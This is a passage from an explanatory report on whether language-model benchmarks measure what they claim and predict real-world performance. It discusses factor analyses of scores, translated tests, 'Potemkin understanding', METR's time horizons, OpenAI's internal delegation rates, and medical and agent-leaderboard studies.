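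Exams borrowed as benchmarks can have gaps that are easy to overlook. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are manageable by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark made only of AIME problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

### Content, convergent and discriminant evidence

Content evidence comes from comparing the questions with a definition of the ability. The makers of a school science test can list the areas of the curriculum and check that each has enough questions, as Schroeder and colleagues did with their twelve areas. No such list exists for "reasoning", so the makers of a reasoning test first have to define the word.

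Scores can provide convergent and discriminant evidence. Kearns argues that if MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical ability, a model that does better than most on one should do better than most on the other. That agreement would be convergent evidence. The two should also agree with each other more than either does with a geography or history quiz, and that difference would be discriminant evidence. If every test agreed equally well with every other, nobody could justify calling one of them a test of mathematical ability.

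Researchers can apply the same logic to traits other than skills. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the example of questionnaires on sexism and racism. Theory and studies of people both suggest that people who hold one of these attitudes tend to hold the other, so a model's scores on the two questionnaires should be related if the questionnaires measure those attitudes in models too.

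Agreement between tests is weak evidence if they share a fault, such as leaked items or a strict answer format.

### What 445 papers reported

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers deal with these questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for machine learning and 2020 to 2024 for language processing. A keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini removed those clearly off the subject, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper kept, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers based on it.

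Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. Makers defined what they were measuring for 78.2% of the benchmarks, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. In 61.2%, the ability combined several smaller ones, which a single score can hide.

Easily available data supplied all the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the items in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. About half (53.4%) included any evidence that they measured what they were said to measure, and 35.2% included a comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities, which could provide convergent evidence.

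These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some that are now among the most closely watched.

A larger limitation is that the reviewers assessed papers rather than models' scores. Questions may require good reasoning even if the paper defines reasoning badly, and a careful definition doesn't prevent models from passing the test by a trick. The review shows that readers often lack grounds for believing a benchmark's label, but finding out whether the label is wrong requires looking at how models score.

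### Factor models

If many models have taken many tests, researchers can look for a few hidden abilities that would explain the pattern of scores. The usual tool is a factor model, which psychologists developed for human test results. With one hidden ability it is

x_ij = λ_i f_j + e_ij,

where x_ij is the score of model j on test i, f_j is the model's hidden ability, λ_i is the test's loading and e_ij is error. In words, score = loading × hidden ability + error. The loading is how strongly scores on the test rise with the ability, and the error covers everything else, including luck and the test's own quirks.

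Researchers don't observe the ability or the loadings, so they infer them from the correlations between tests. Suppose the ability and every test score are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests that correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 would fit loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The ability would then account for 81% of the variation on the first test (0.9²) but only 49% on the third (0.7²).

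A statistical model of several abilities includes a term for each. Two mathematics tests that load on the same factor would be convergent evidence, and a history test that loads on it much less would be discriminant evidence.

Language models' scores on different tasks tend to correlate strongly. Kearns analyzed the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language exercises. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. It was 0.93 between two tasks that both involve looking up the properties of listed objects, and 0.11 between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars. The scores therefore provide some discriminant evidence, but the same models still have a strong tendency to do well on everything.

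### Predicting most scores from a few

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Developers don't run every test, so only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores were available. They predicted the missing scores using different numbers of hidden factors, and two factors gave the most accurate results.

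The program BenchPress predicts a model's benchmark score by starting from the overall average and adjusting for the model's general strength and the benchmark's difficulty. It then adds a correction based on two hidden factors. In a test, it predicted a withheld half of each model's known scores from the other half, with a median error of 4.6 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for a small set of benchmarks that would predict all the others. The best five were GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (both sets of expert-level questions), MMLU-Pro, the programming contest site Codeforces and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. The median error with these five was 3.93 points, but the 4.6 figure is a fairer estimate. The 3.93 is too low because it includes the five known scores as predictions with no error, and because they chose the five using the same data they used to measure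 the error.

An error of that size is small for a rough estimate of how good a model is, but large for a buyer choosing between two models a couple of points apart. BenchPress ordered pairs of models correctly 92.1% of the time when their true scores differed by at least five points, and 83.8% of the time across all pairs that weren't tied.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on one benchmark after hiding all the others on the same topic, such as every other mathematics test when the target was a mathematics test. The prediction errors didn't detectably increase. They did increase when the researchers hid the benchmarks whose scores had been most similar to the target's, whatever their topic. If mathematics tests shared a distinct mathematical ability, hiding them should have made the predictions worse. The topic labels may be too crude to reveal such an ability, and a coding test may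 require some of the same skills as a mathematics test. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that the 133 benchmarks measure anything close to 133 separate abilities.

Two factors explained over 90% of the variation in blocks of the table with no missing scores. This is weaker evidence that two factors are enough than it first appears, because the blocks were small. One had 42 models but only four benchmarks, so it could have at most four factors. Another had 13 benchmarks but only six models.

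### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, uses the overlap between benchmarks to compare models that have taken different tests. It gives each model one ability number, and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. It then fits all these numbers together so that an S-shaped curve comes as close as possible to the known scores:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−steepness × (ability − difficulty))).

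Suppose two benchmarks both have a steepness of 1, and model A scores 50% on the hard one and 88% on the easy one. By the formula, A's ability equals the hard test's difficulty and is two units above the easy test's. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above A, so its predicted score on the easy test is 95%. In the same way, Epoch AI can use models that took both an old benchmark and its replacement to compare models from different years, even when the old benchmark no longer separates the best models.

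The index uses a single ability number because its designers chose that form, so the number alone is not evidence that models have a single ability. In an article for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham examined what the number leaves out. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that he found a general dimension and a smaller one that depended on which company had made the model. He called the second "claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

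### Separating size from ability

Language models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them, usually score higher on almost everything. Kearns suspected that the "general ability" earlier researchers had found mostly reflected model size. When he fitted an ordinary factor model to the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on that factor.

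His alternative, the structured capabilities model, has an extra layer. Leaving out the matrix notation, it is

ability = weight × log(size) + remainder

score = loading × ability + error.

A model's size affects its abilities, which affect its scores, and each test has its own error. Models of the same size can therefore differ in ability, and test error can give equally able models different scores. Kearns fitted five abilities and transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the way improvement slows as a score nears 100%.

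The single dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The tasks that loaded on the largest factor involved simple lists and formulas. The second was strongest on tasks such as detecting sarcasm. The third, found mostly in the biggest models, involved keeping track of something over several steps.

Transforming the scores split the dominant factor. Kearns attributes the change to treating size separately, but when he transformed the scores and left size out, the factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. A straight-line model may have needed one large factor partly because it was describing curved relationships. Including size improved two statistics that balance accuracy against complexity, but made the plain measures of fit slightly worse.

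To test whether the estimated abilities carried over to a new test, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to learn how it related to those abilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method that ignores test-specific error and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone.

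Knowing a language model's other scores clearly gives much better predictions than knowing only its size. The advantage of Kearns's method over the rival method is doubtful. His method had lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but two equally good methods would split at least that unevenly by chance more than a third of the time, and his own test found no significant difference (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap in average error comes from a single task, which both methods predicted badly.

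### Is the common factor an ability?

One possible explanation for the correlations between benchmark scores is that language models have a general ability, somewhat like general intelligence in people, and that most benchmarks measure it. Another is that models with more parameters also tend to have more and better training data, more practice on test-like tasks and more skill with common answer formats. Correlations would be high under either explanation, so finding more of them won't help decide between the two.

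A correlation between two measures doesn't show that one ability produces both. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age, and the correlation mostly disappears among children of the same age. Kearns similarly controlled for model size. After he removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the common factor but far from all of it.

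The analogy also has a limit. Making a model larger may be what gives it a general ability, so size can't be treated simply as a nuisance to remove. But a larger model may instead improve at twenty separate skills at once, and the scores would look the same in either case.

Researchers could separate these possibilities better by training a model on one kind of task and seeing what else improves than by surveying existing models. Improvement on unfamiliar tasks would suggest a general ability, while improvement only on similar tasks would suggest practice. The training experiments with MuSR and MMLU give some support to the practice explanation, but they used fairly small models and narrow training, so they don't rule out a general ability that comes from broad training at a much larger scale.

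Researchers can test the influence of format with a design that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. The design measures each of at least two abilities, such as mathematics and history, in at least two ways, such as multiple-choice and open questions. The scores mainly reflect the subject if the two mathematics tests agree best, and the format if the two multiple-choice tests do. Researchers can't run this check on Kearns's data because all 19 tasks were multiple choice.

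The correlations also depend on which models are included. Zeng and Papailiopoulos included models with one billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, and in such a varied group the weak models do badly at everything and the strong ones well. The correlations might be much lower among the five best. Openly available models also include many modified copies of the same few originals. Kearns reports that when Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in such a collection, they cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. Kearns left out only models with missing results, so his 4,395 models provide less independent information than 4,395 unrelated models would.

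Readers can use the common factor to predict roughly how a model will do on another standard benchmark without deciding what the factor is. For now, though, the factor explains scores poorly, so a claim that a model "can reason" needs evidence that something more specific than general strength is behind its score.

### A translated test and local knowledge

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of that kind in translated benchmarks. Developers often machine-translate MMLU from English to test models in other languages. A high score on Swedish MMLU could reflect good Swedish, wide general knowledge or knowledge of Sweden, though the original questions contain little about Sweden.

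Twenty-nine models answered MMLU questions machine-translated into Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. The same models also took tests that people had written in those languages, which made seven pairs of tests to compare. About 94% of pairs of models ranked in the same order on translated MMLU as on Skolprov, a set of Swedish university entrance and professional exams. On SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events, the figure was only about 75%, where chance would give 50%.

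Strong models do well on most tests, so close agreement between translated MMLU scores and local test scores might only reflect general strength. Thellmann and colleagues therefore first predicted each model's score on the local test from its size and its score on a reading test in the same language. They then measured how much adding the translated MMLU score improved the prediction. It explained another 12.8% of the variation in Skolprov scores, but the improvement for SwedishFacts was indistinguishable from chance.

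The Danish citizenship test and translated MMLU ranked about 91% of model pairs in the same order. But once the researchers accounted for a model's size and reading score, its MMLU score explained less than 1% more of the variation in citizenship test scores. Most of the apparent agreement came from model size and reading ability, which have little to do with Danish society.

The translated score clearly added information in four of the seven pairs and added nothing detectable in one. In the other two, the evidence was fragile. Local content alone doesn't explain the pattern, because one of the four pairs included a Norwegian quiz full of questions about Norway. SwedishFacts was also the only test with open questions, so its format may partly explain its result. Translated MMLU would probably be enough for a company choosing a model for Swedish exam preparation, but it would leave out most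 of what the company wants to know if the model will answer questions about Swedish public life.

### Human exams and "Potemkin understanding"

Many benchmarks reuse exams written for people, on the assumption that a good score means the same thing for a model. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) compares this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. Test makers choose items and interpret scores by studying people, and that work may not apply to anything else.

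*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact version of the argument. An exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but this works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make that mistake in every haiku, so one or two questions will expose it. The paper defines a keystone as a smallest set of questions that catches every human misunderstanding of a concept. A person who answers them all correctly must have understood the concept.

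A model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does and still answer the keystone questions correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. They describe human exams as valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. That condition is stricter than necessary, because an exam would still work if its questions happened to reveal the misunderstandings peculiar to models. But nobody designed the questions for that purpose, so the burden of proof is on whoever relies on the exam.

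To look for such cases, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

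In the third task, the models had to say whether something was an example of the concept. They were wrong about 28% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that pure guessing would count as 1, which is why the published failure rate is 0.55.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. This is a good objection, because it means that defining a concept correctly doesn't show understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of it by also requiring models to classify several examples correctly before crediting them with the concept. They found that models that met this requirement were only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But that is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 95% chance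 of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

The post also criticizes the study for having no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they say no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. Some of the tasks have debatable answers. For the psychology concepts, hired experts judged whether posts from an online forum showed a particular bias, and a model that disagreed with them may still have understood the concept. The post goes too far in halving all three failure rates, because the paper describes doubling only where a guess would be right half the time.

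The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are probably too high for current ones, but the argument about keystones doesn't depend on those rates. Leading models still sometimes got Kelly and colleagues' easy questions wrong in November 2026, which suggests that models' mistakes continue to differ from people's. A useful next experiment would give the definition and application tasks to both current models and people, and compare how often each fails to apply a concept after defining it correctly. If people failed nearly as often as models, the gap would be an ordinary weakness of exams. If people rarely failed, a model's correct definition would be much weaker evidence of understanding than a student's.

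## Transfer: whether scores predict results in real use

The fifth premise is that the ability a benchmark measures carries over to the target domain. A benchmark can measure an ability well and still predict poorly how the model performs in real use. The most direct check is to compare scores with a criterion, which yields criterion evidence. A criterion is an outcome outside the benchmark that the scores are supposed to predict, such as whether a patient gets the right treatment. In METR's merge reviews, for example, maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

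### Why good criteria are scarce

Benchmark scores come out on the day a model is released, when buyers are deciding whether to use it, but the outcomes that matter most tend to appear later. A patch may run for a year before anyone discovers that it made the program hard to change, and by then the model that wrote it may have been withdrawn.

After six months with a model, users also know how to phrase a request and which answers to double-check, so their results depend on their own skill as well as the model's ability. When a company compares its results from this year's model with last year's, part of the difference comes from its staff's habits.

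A third difficulty is that people choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose an agent completes 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If staff give it 50 of each, it completes 50% overall. Once they learn what it is good at, they might give it 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, which would raise its success rate to 74% even though the agent hasn't changed. Now suppose a better agent completes 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. If staff trust it with harder work and give it 30 easy tasks and 70 hard ones, its success rate is 55%, lower than the old agent's 74%, even though it is better at both kinds of task.

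Researchers can get around this by randomly choosing which tasks people do with AI. METR did so in 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in public software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools, which at the time mostly meant Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. So users' own impressions, which are the easiest measure to collect, were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

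That result came from models that are now far out of date. When METR returned to the question in February 2026, developers from the first trial were taking about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to be randomly assigned to do them without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helped most, the trial missed the largest savings.

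### METR's time horizon

Most benchmark scores are in units that mean nothing outside the test. It is hard to say, for example, what a score of 80% on multiple-choice questions should predict about a model's performance in a job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, proposed measuring models in human working time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts, regardless of how long the model takes.

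Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out how METR arrives at the number. The version they studied has 228 software tasks, each with a program that scores the result. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. Each model then tries the tasks repeatedly without help. METR fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which it crosses 50%. The curve has the form

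chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. With h at two hours and β at 1, the model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of six-hour tasks. It would therefore have an 80% horizon of half an hour. For GPT-4, a model from 2023, Nguyen and Fithian put the 50% horizon at four minutes.

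The human completion times used to calculate METR's time horizons are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. As of January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its suite. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included and found that the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one engineer and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

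Each extra minute a task takes a person doesn't always add the same difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. A fairly small improvement could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold rise, to five hours, would take a much larger one.

By early 2026, few tasks were still hard enough to test the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year.

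*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (about 40 hours), and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. So progress on these tasks was well ahead of Cotra's central forecast.

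Models did less well where the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving on at least the first task. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago models were "clearly below" it.

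The way models are trained gives a reason to expect this split. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This is easiest when a program can check the answers, which also makes it easier to build a benchmark. Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to verify, and warned that it might not extend to other work. If tasks that are easy to test are also easy to train on, benchmarks will tend to contain the tasks on which models are strongest, even when nobody has trained on the test items or chosen them to make a model look good.

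### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Until recently there was little data from real use to compare with these horizons, because companies published almost nothing about how often agents succeeded at ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives success rates for agents used by the company's own research staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human intervention 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

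The type of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. That gap is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two lengths. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as stumbling on core software engineering. A team could not work out its own success rate from the company's average, because the rate would depend on its mix of tasks. A team that split its requests evenly between these two jobs would have a 52% success rate, while one that mostly wanted its training runs monitored would have a rate closer to 79%.

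In an earlier post with the same main title, published in September, OpenAI explained how it judged success. An AI agent classified each session, and OpenAI used the estimated time a person would need as a stand-in for difficulty. Its charts left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate considerably. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, the published rate would be 50%, while the real one could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

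According to the same post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention, so the overall success rate on those tasks was more than double the unassisted rate. If that proportion was still the same in October, when the unassisted rate was 35%, agents were completing over 70% of tasks in that band once successes with human help are included. The overall rate is more relevant to a researcher who wants a collaborator and doesn't mind answering occasional questions, while the unassisted rate is more relevant to someone who wants to replace a researcher.

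These are still the best published data on real delegation, but the selection problem fully applies to them because OpenAI's researchers delegate what they think an agent can do. OpenAI says they have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks over the year. Sorting tasks by length removes only some of that effect, since a three-hour task delegated in October may be harder than one delegated in March. If so, the agents have improved by more than the rates suggest.

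Spending shows the same trend. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, up from modest amounts at the start of the year. Heavy use is some evidence of good results, since people don't usually keep using a tool that wastes their time. But it is weak evidence, because the developers in METR's first trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down, and OpenAI's researchers aren't spending their own money.

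### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

A horizon of a working week seems hard to reconcile with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, and the writer Ramez Naam thinks they can't be reconciled. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the 80% horizons that benchmarks imply with those he derives from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He infers the benchmark horizons from models' ratings on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than taking them directly from METR. He estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure. That implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI.

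The published success rates give a rough check on the 12 minutes. Treat each band as a single length near its middle, 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer ones. Success rates of 46% and 35% then fit a curve with a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and a β of 0.66. METR gives the formula for the 80% horizon as

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β),

which comes to about 16 minutes. Naam's figure is in the right region.

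On benchmarks, METR's 80% horizons have tended to be about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours suggests an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. That is 30 times 16 minutes, close to Naam's ratio of 33. But by the same rule, his 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of more than three working weeks, and METR's update put recent models at about one working week. The 133-fold ratio is therefore probably too large. Using 80% horizons also widens the gap. At 50%, the horizons are 40 hours and 2.2 hours, a ratio of about 18.

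Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. The choice of threshold affects this comparison even more. Applying the same method to the March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By October the 50% horizon had grown 2.6 times, to 2.2 hours, as agents became much better at long tasks. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would give growth of 3.8 times over those seven months, so real use lagged, but not hugely. The 80% horizon, the task length at which people could mostly rely on agents, grew only 1.3 times, from 13 minutes to 16.

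This calculation uses two success rates for each month, and 16 minutes is far below either band. OpenAI's success rates for short tasks would be better evidence than any curve.

Naam lists three objections to his argument. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure. This weakens the 133-fold ratio somewhat, but the 33-fold ratio much less, because a rough calculation from METR's own horizon gives nearly the same figure. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. METR studied AI's effect on research at Anthropic and reported in November that AI might be doubling the pace of progress. But the published version is heavily redacted, and Naam complains that Anthropic had the most important evidence removed.

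The remaining objection, which may be the most damaging of the three, is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a crash caused by a broken machine, or to analyse a file that no longer exists. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of delegated tasks is impossible, but suppose it is 15% at every task length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would then have to complete 94% of the possible ones. If the share were 20%, it would have to complete all of them, and the 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable the agent was. The 50% horizon would fall much less. A fixed share of impossible tasks would therefore produce the pattern in OpenAI's figures, where the 50% horizon grows quickly and the 80% horizon stays flat.

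The two horizons are also based on different ways of timing tasks. METR times engineers who are new to the code. In the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on some tasks from METR's own software as the people who maintained it. OpenAI's figures are for work in its own projects. If its estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task that counts as two hours at OpenAI might count as ten or more on METR's scale. That could account for much of an 18-fold gap between the horizons, though METR's comparison covered only a handful of tasks.

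Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon doesn't guarantee that a model can take over a colleague's work for a week. METR wrote in its first post on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that it was unclear how the measure corresponds to real-world impact. Naam's further claim, that models are far less capable than the charts suggest, is harder to establish from these numbers, because the ratio reflects both the model's weaknesses and differences in how the two sides count time, help and failure.

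### Meeting an employer's standard

A more direct approach is to give models real work and have the people who normally do it judge the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) did this with six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The index may still have ranked the models correctly, but it doesn't show where on its scale an acceptable employee would be.

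Averages can also hide how bad failures are. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares models' work with samples from professionals, and by OpenAI's count ChatGPT 5.2 matched or beat the professionals 74.9% of the time. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested a related model, Codex 5.2, on a task from a 2016 statistics competition. Contestants saw only a detailed description of the data and had to write a single program to estimate a treatment's effect in each of 7,700 datasets. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the right answers. Perrett and colleagues gave Codex the same instructions 20 times and compared its programs with those of the statisticians who had entered.

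Three of the 20 programs crashed. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries, and none matched the best. Five of the others produced badly wrong results, two of them off by more than 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where 0.8 counts as a large effect. A benchmark that marks answers only as right or wrong would score such an error the same as a slightly wrong answer.

Those two errors are so large that any analyst who glanced at the output would throw it away. The smaller mistakes would do more harm, because most of the programs produced margins of error that were too narrow but looked normal. The comparison also favours the human entrants, who had chosen to compete in their own speciality, whereas Codex got one attempt per program and no data to test it on. Codex 5.2 is also about a year old. Still, the study measures how the same request turns out when someone makes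 it 20 times, which a user would want to know and few benchmarks report.

### Patients, doctors and simulated cases

In all of these studies, a model worked alone or with an expert. Many users are not experts, and the clearest evidence of how this affects results comes from medicine.

In 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a randomised study from the University of Oxford, led by Andrew Bean. Researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

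When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The conversations show why accuracy fell from 95% to 34%. People often left out important symptoms, as patients do. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, but many people didn't recognize it among the other suggestions or didn't include it in their answer. Roughly half of the fall therefore happened before the model had given its advice, and half afterwards. A medical exam can't measure either loss, because the question already contains the relevant facts and the examiner reads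 the model's answer directly.

All three models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. A newer model may ask more follow-up questions and give one clear recommendation instead of a list, which would help with both problems. Only another trial with real people can show whether it helps enough. When the Oxford team replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, the simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results did not predict well how real patients would do.

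Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it reports 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians.

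This is a much better test of diagnosis than an exam, since the system has to work out what it needs to know. But the cases were simulated, so every question got a straight answer, whereas real patients may forget symptoms, misunderstand words like "acute" or choose not to mention their drinking. The two studies are compatible. Microsoft's suggests that an AI system can diagnose better than a generalist when the information is available on request, and Oxford's shows that members of the public, using older models, neither supplied the information nor made good use of the advice. A hospital where a trained nurse enters the findings and a doctor reads the output would be closer to Microsoft's conditions, while someone at home asking a chatbot about a headache is closer to Oxford's.

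### Ranking agents by how well the ranking holds

Outcomes in real use are hard to collect, but benchmark developers could at least check whether their results hold up on a different test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) proposes that leaderboards rank agents by predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between an agent's rank on the benchmark and its rank on tasks outside it.

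In one competition, 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance, with a public leaderboard and a hidden final test. A rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.69 for 20 teams on the planning track. It was −0.13 for 13 teams on the execution track, so the public ranking there did not predict the final one.

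Public results may still have predicted hidden ones. With 13 teams, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive. The planning result is firmer, but there a team's public rank was a fairly good guide to its hidden rank. Hidden planning scores still averaged 11.3 points lower than public ones, and many of the 20 teams were tied, with only eight different public scores among them. Both correlations would also have been lower if the teams were of similar ability.

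Patel and colleagues suggest three ways to create the outside tasks. The mildest is to hold back a random part of the benchmark. A stronger test is to rank agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and check whether the order holds on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The third is to reword requests, rename machines, shift dates or add irrelevant detail. An agent's final rating would be its average score minus two penalties, one for a rank that varies between these tests and one for uneven scores across tasks.

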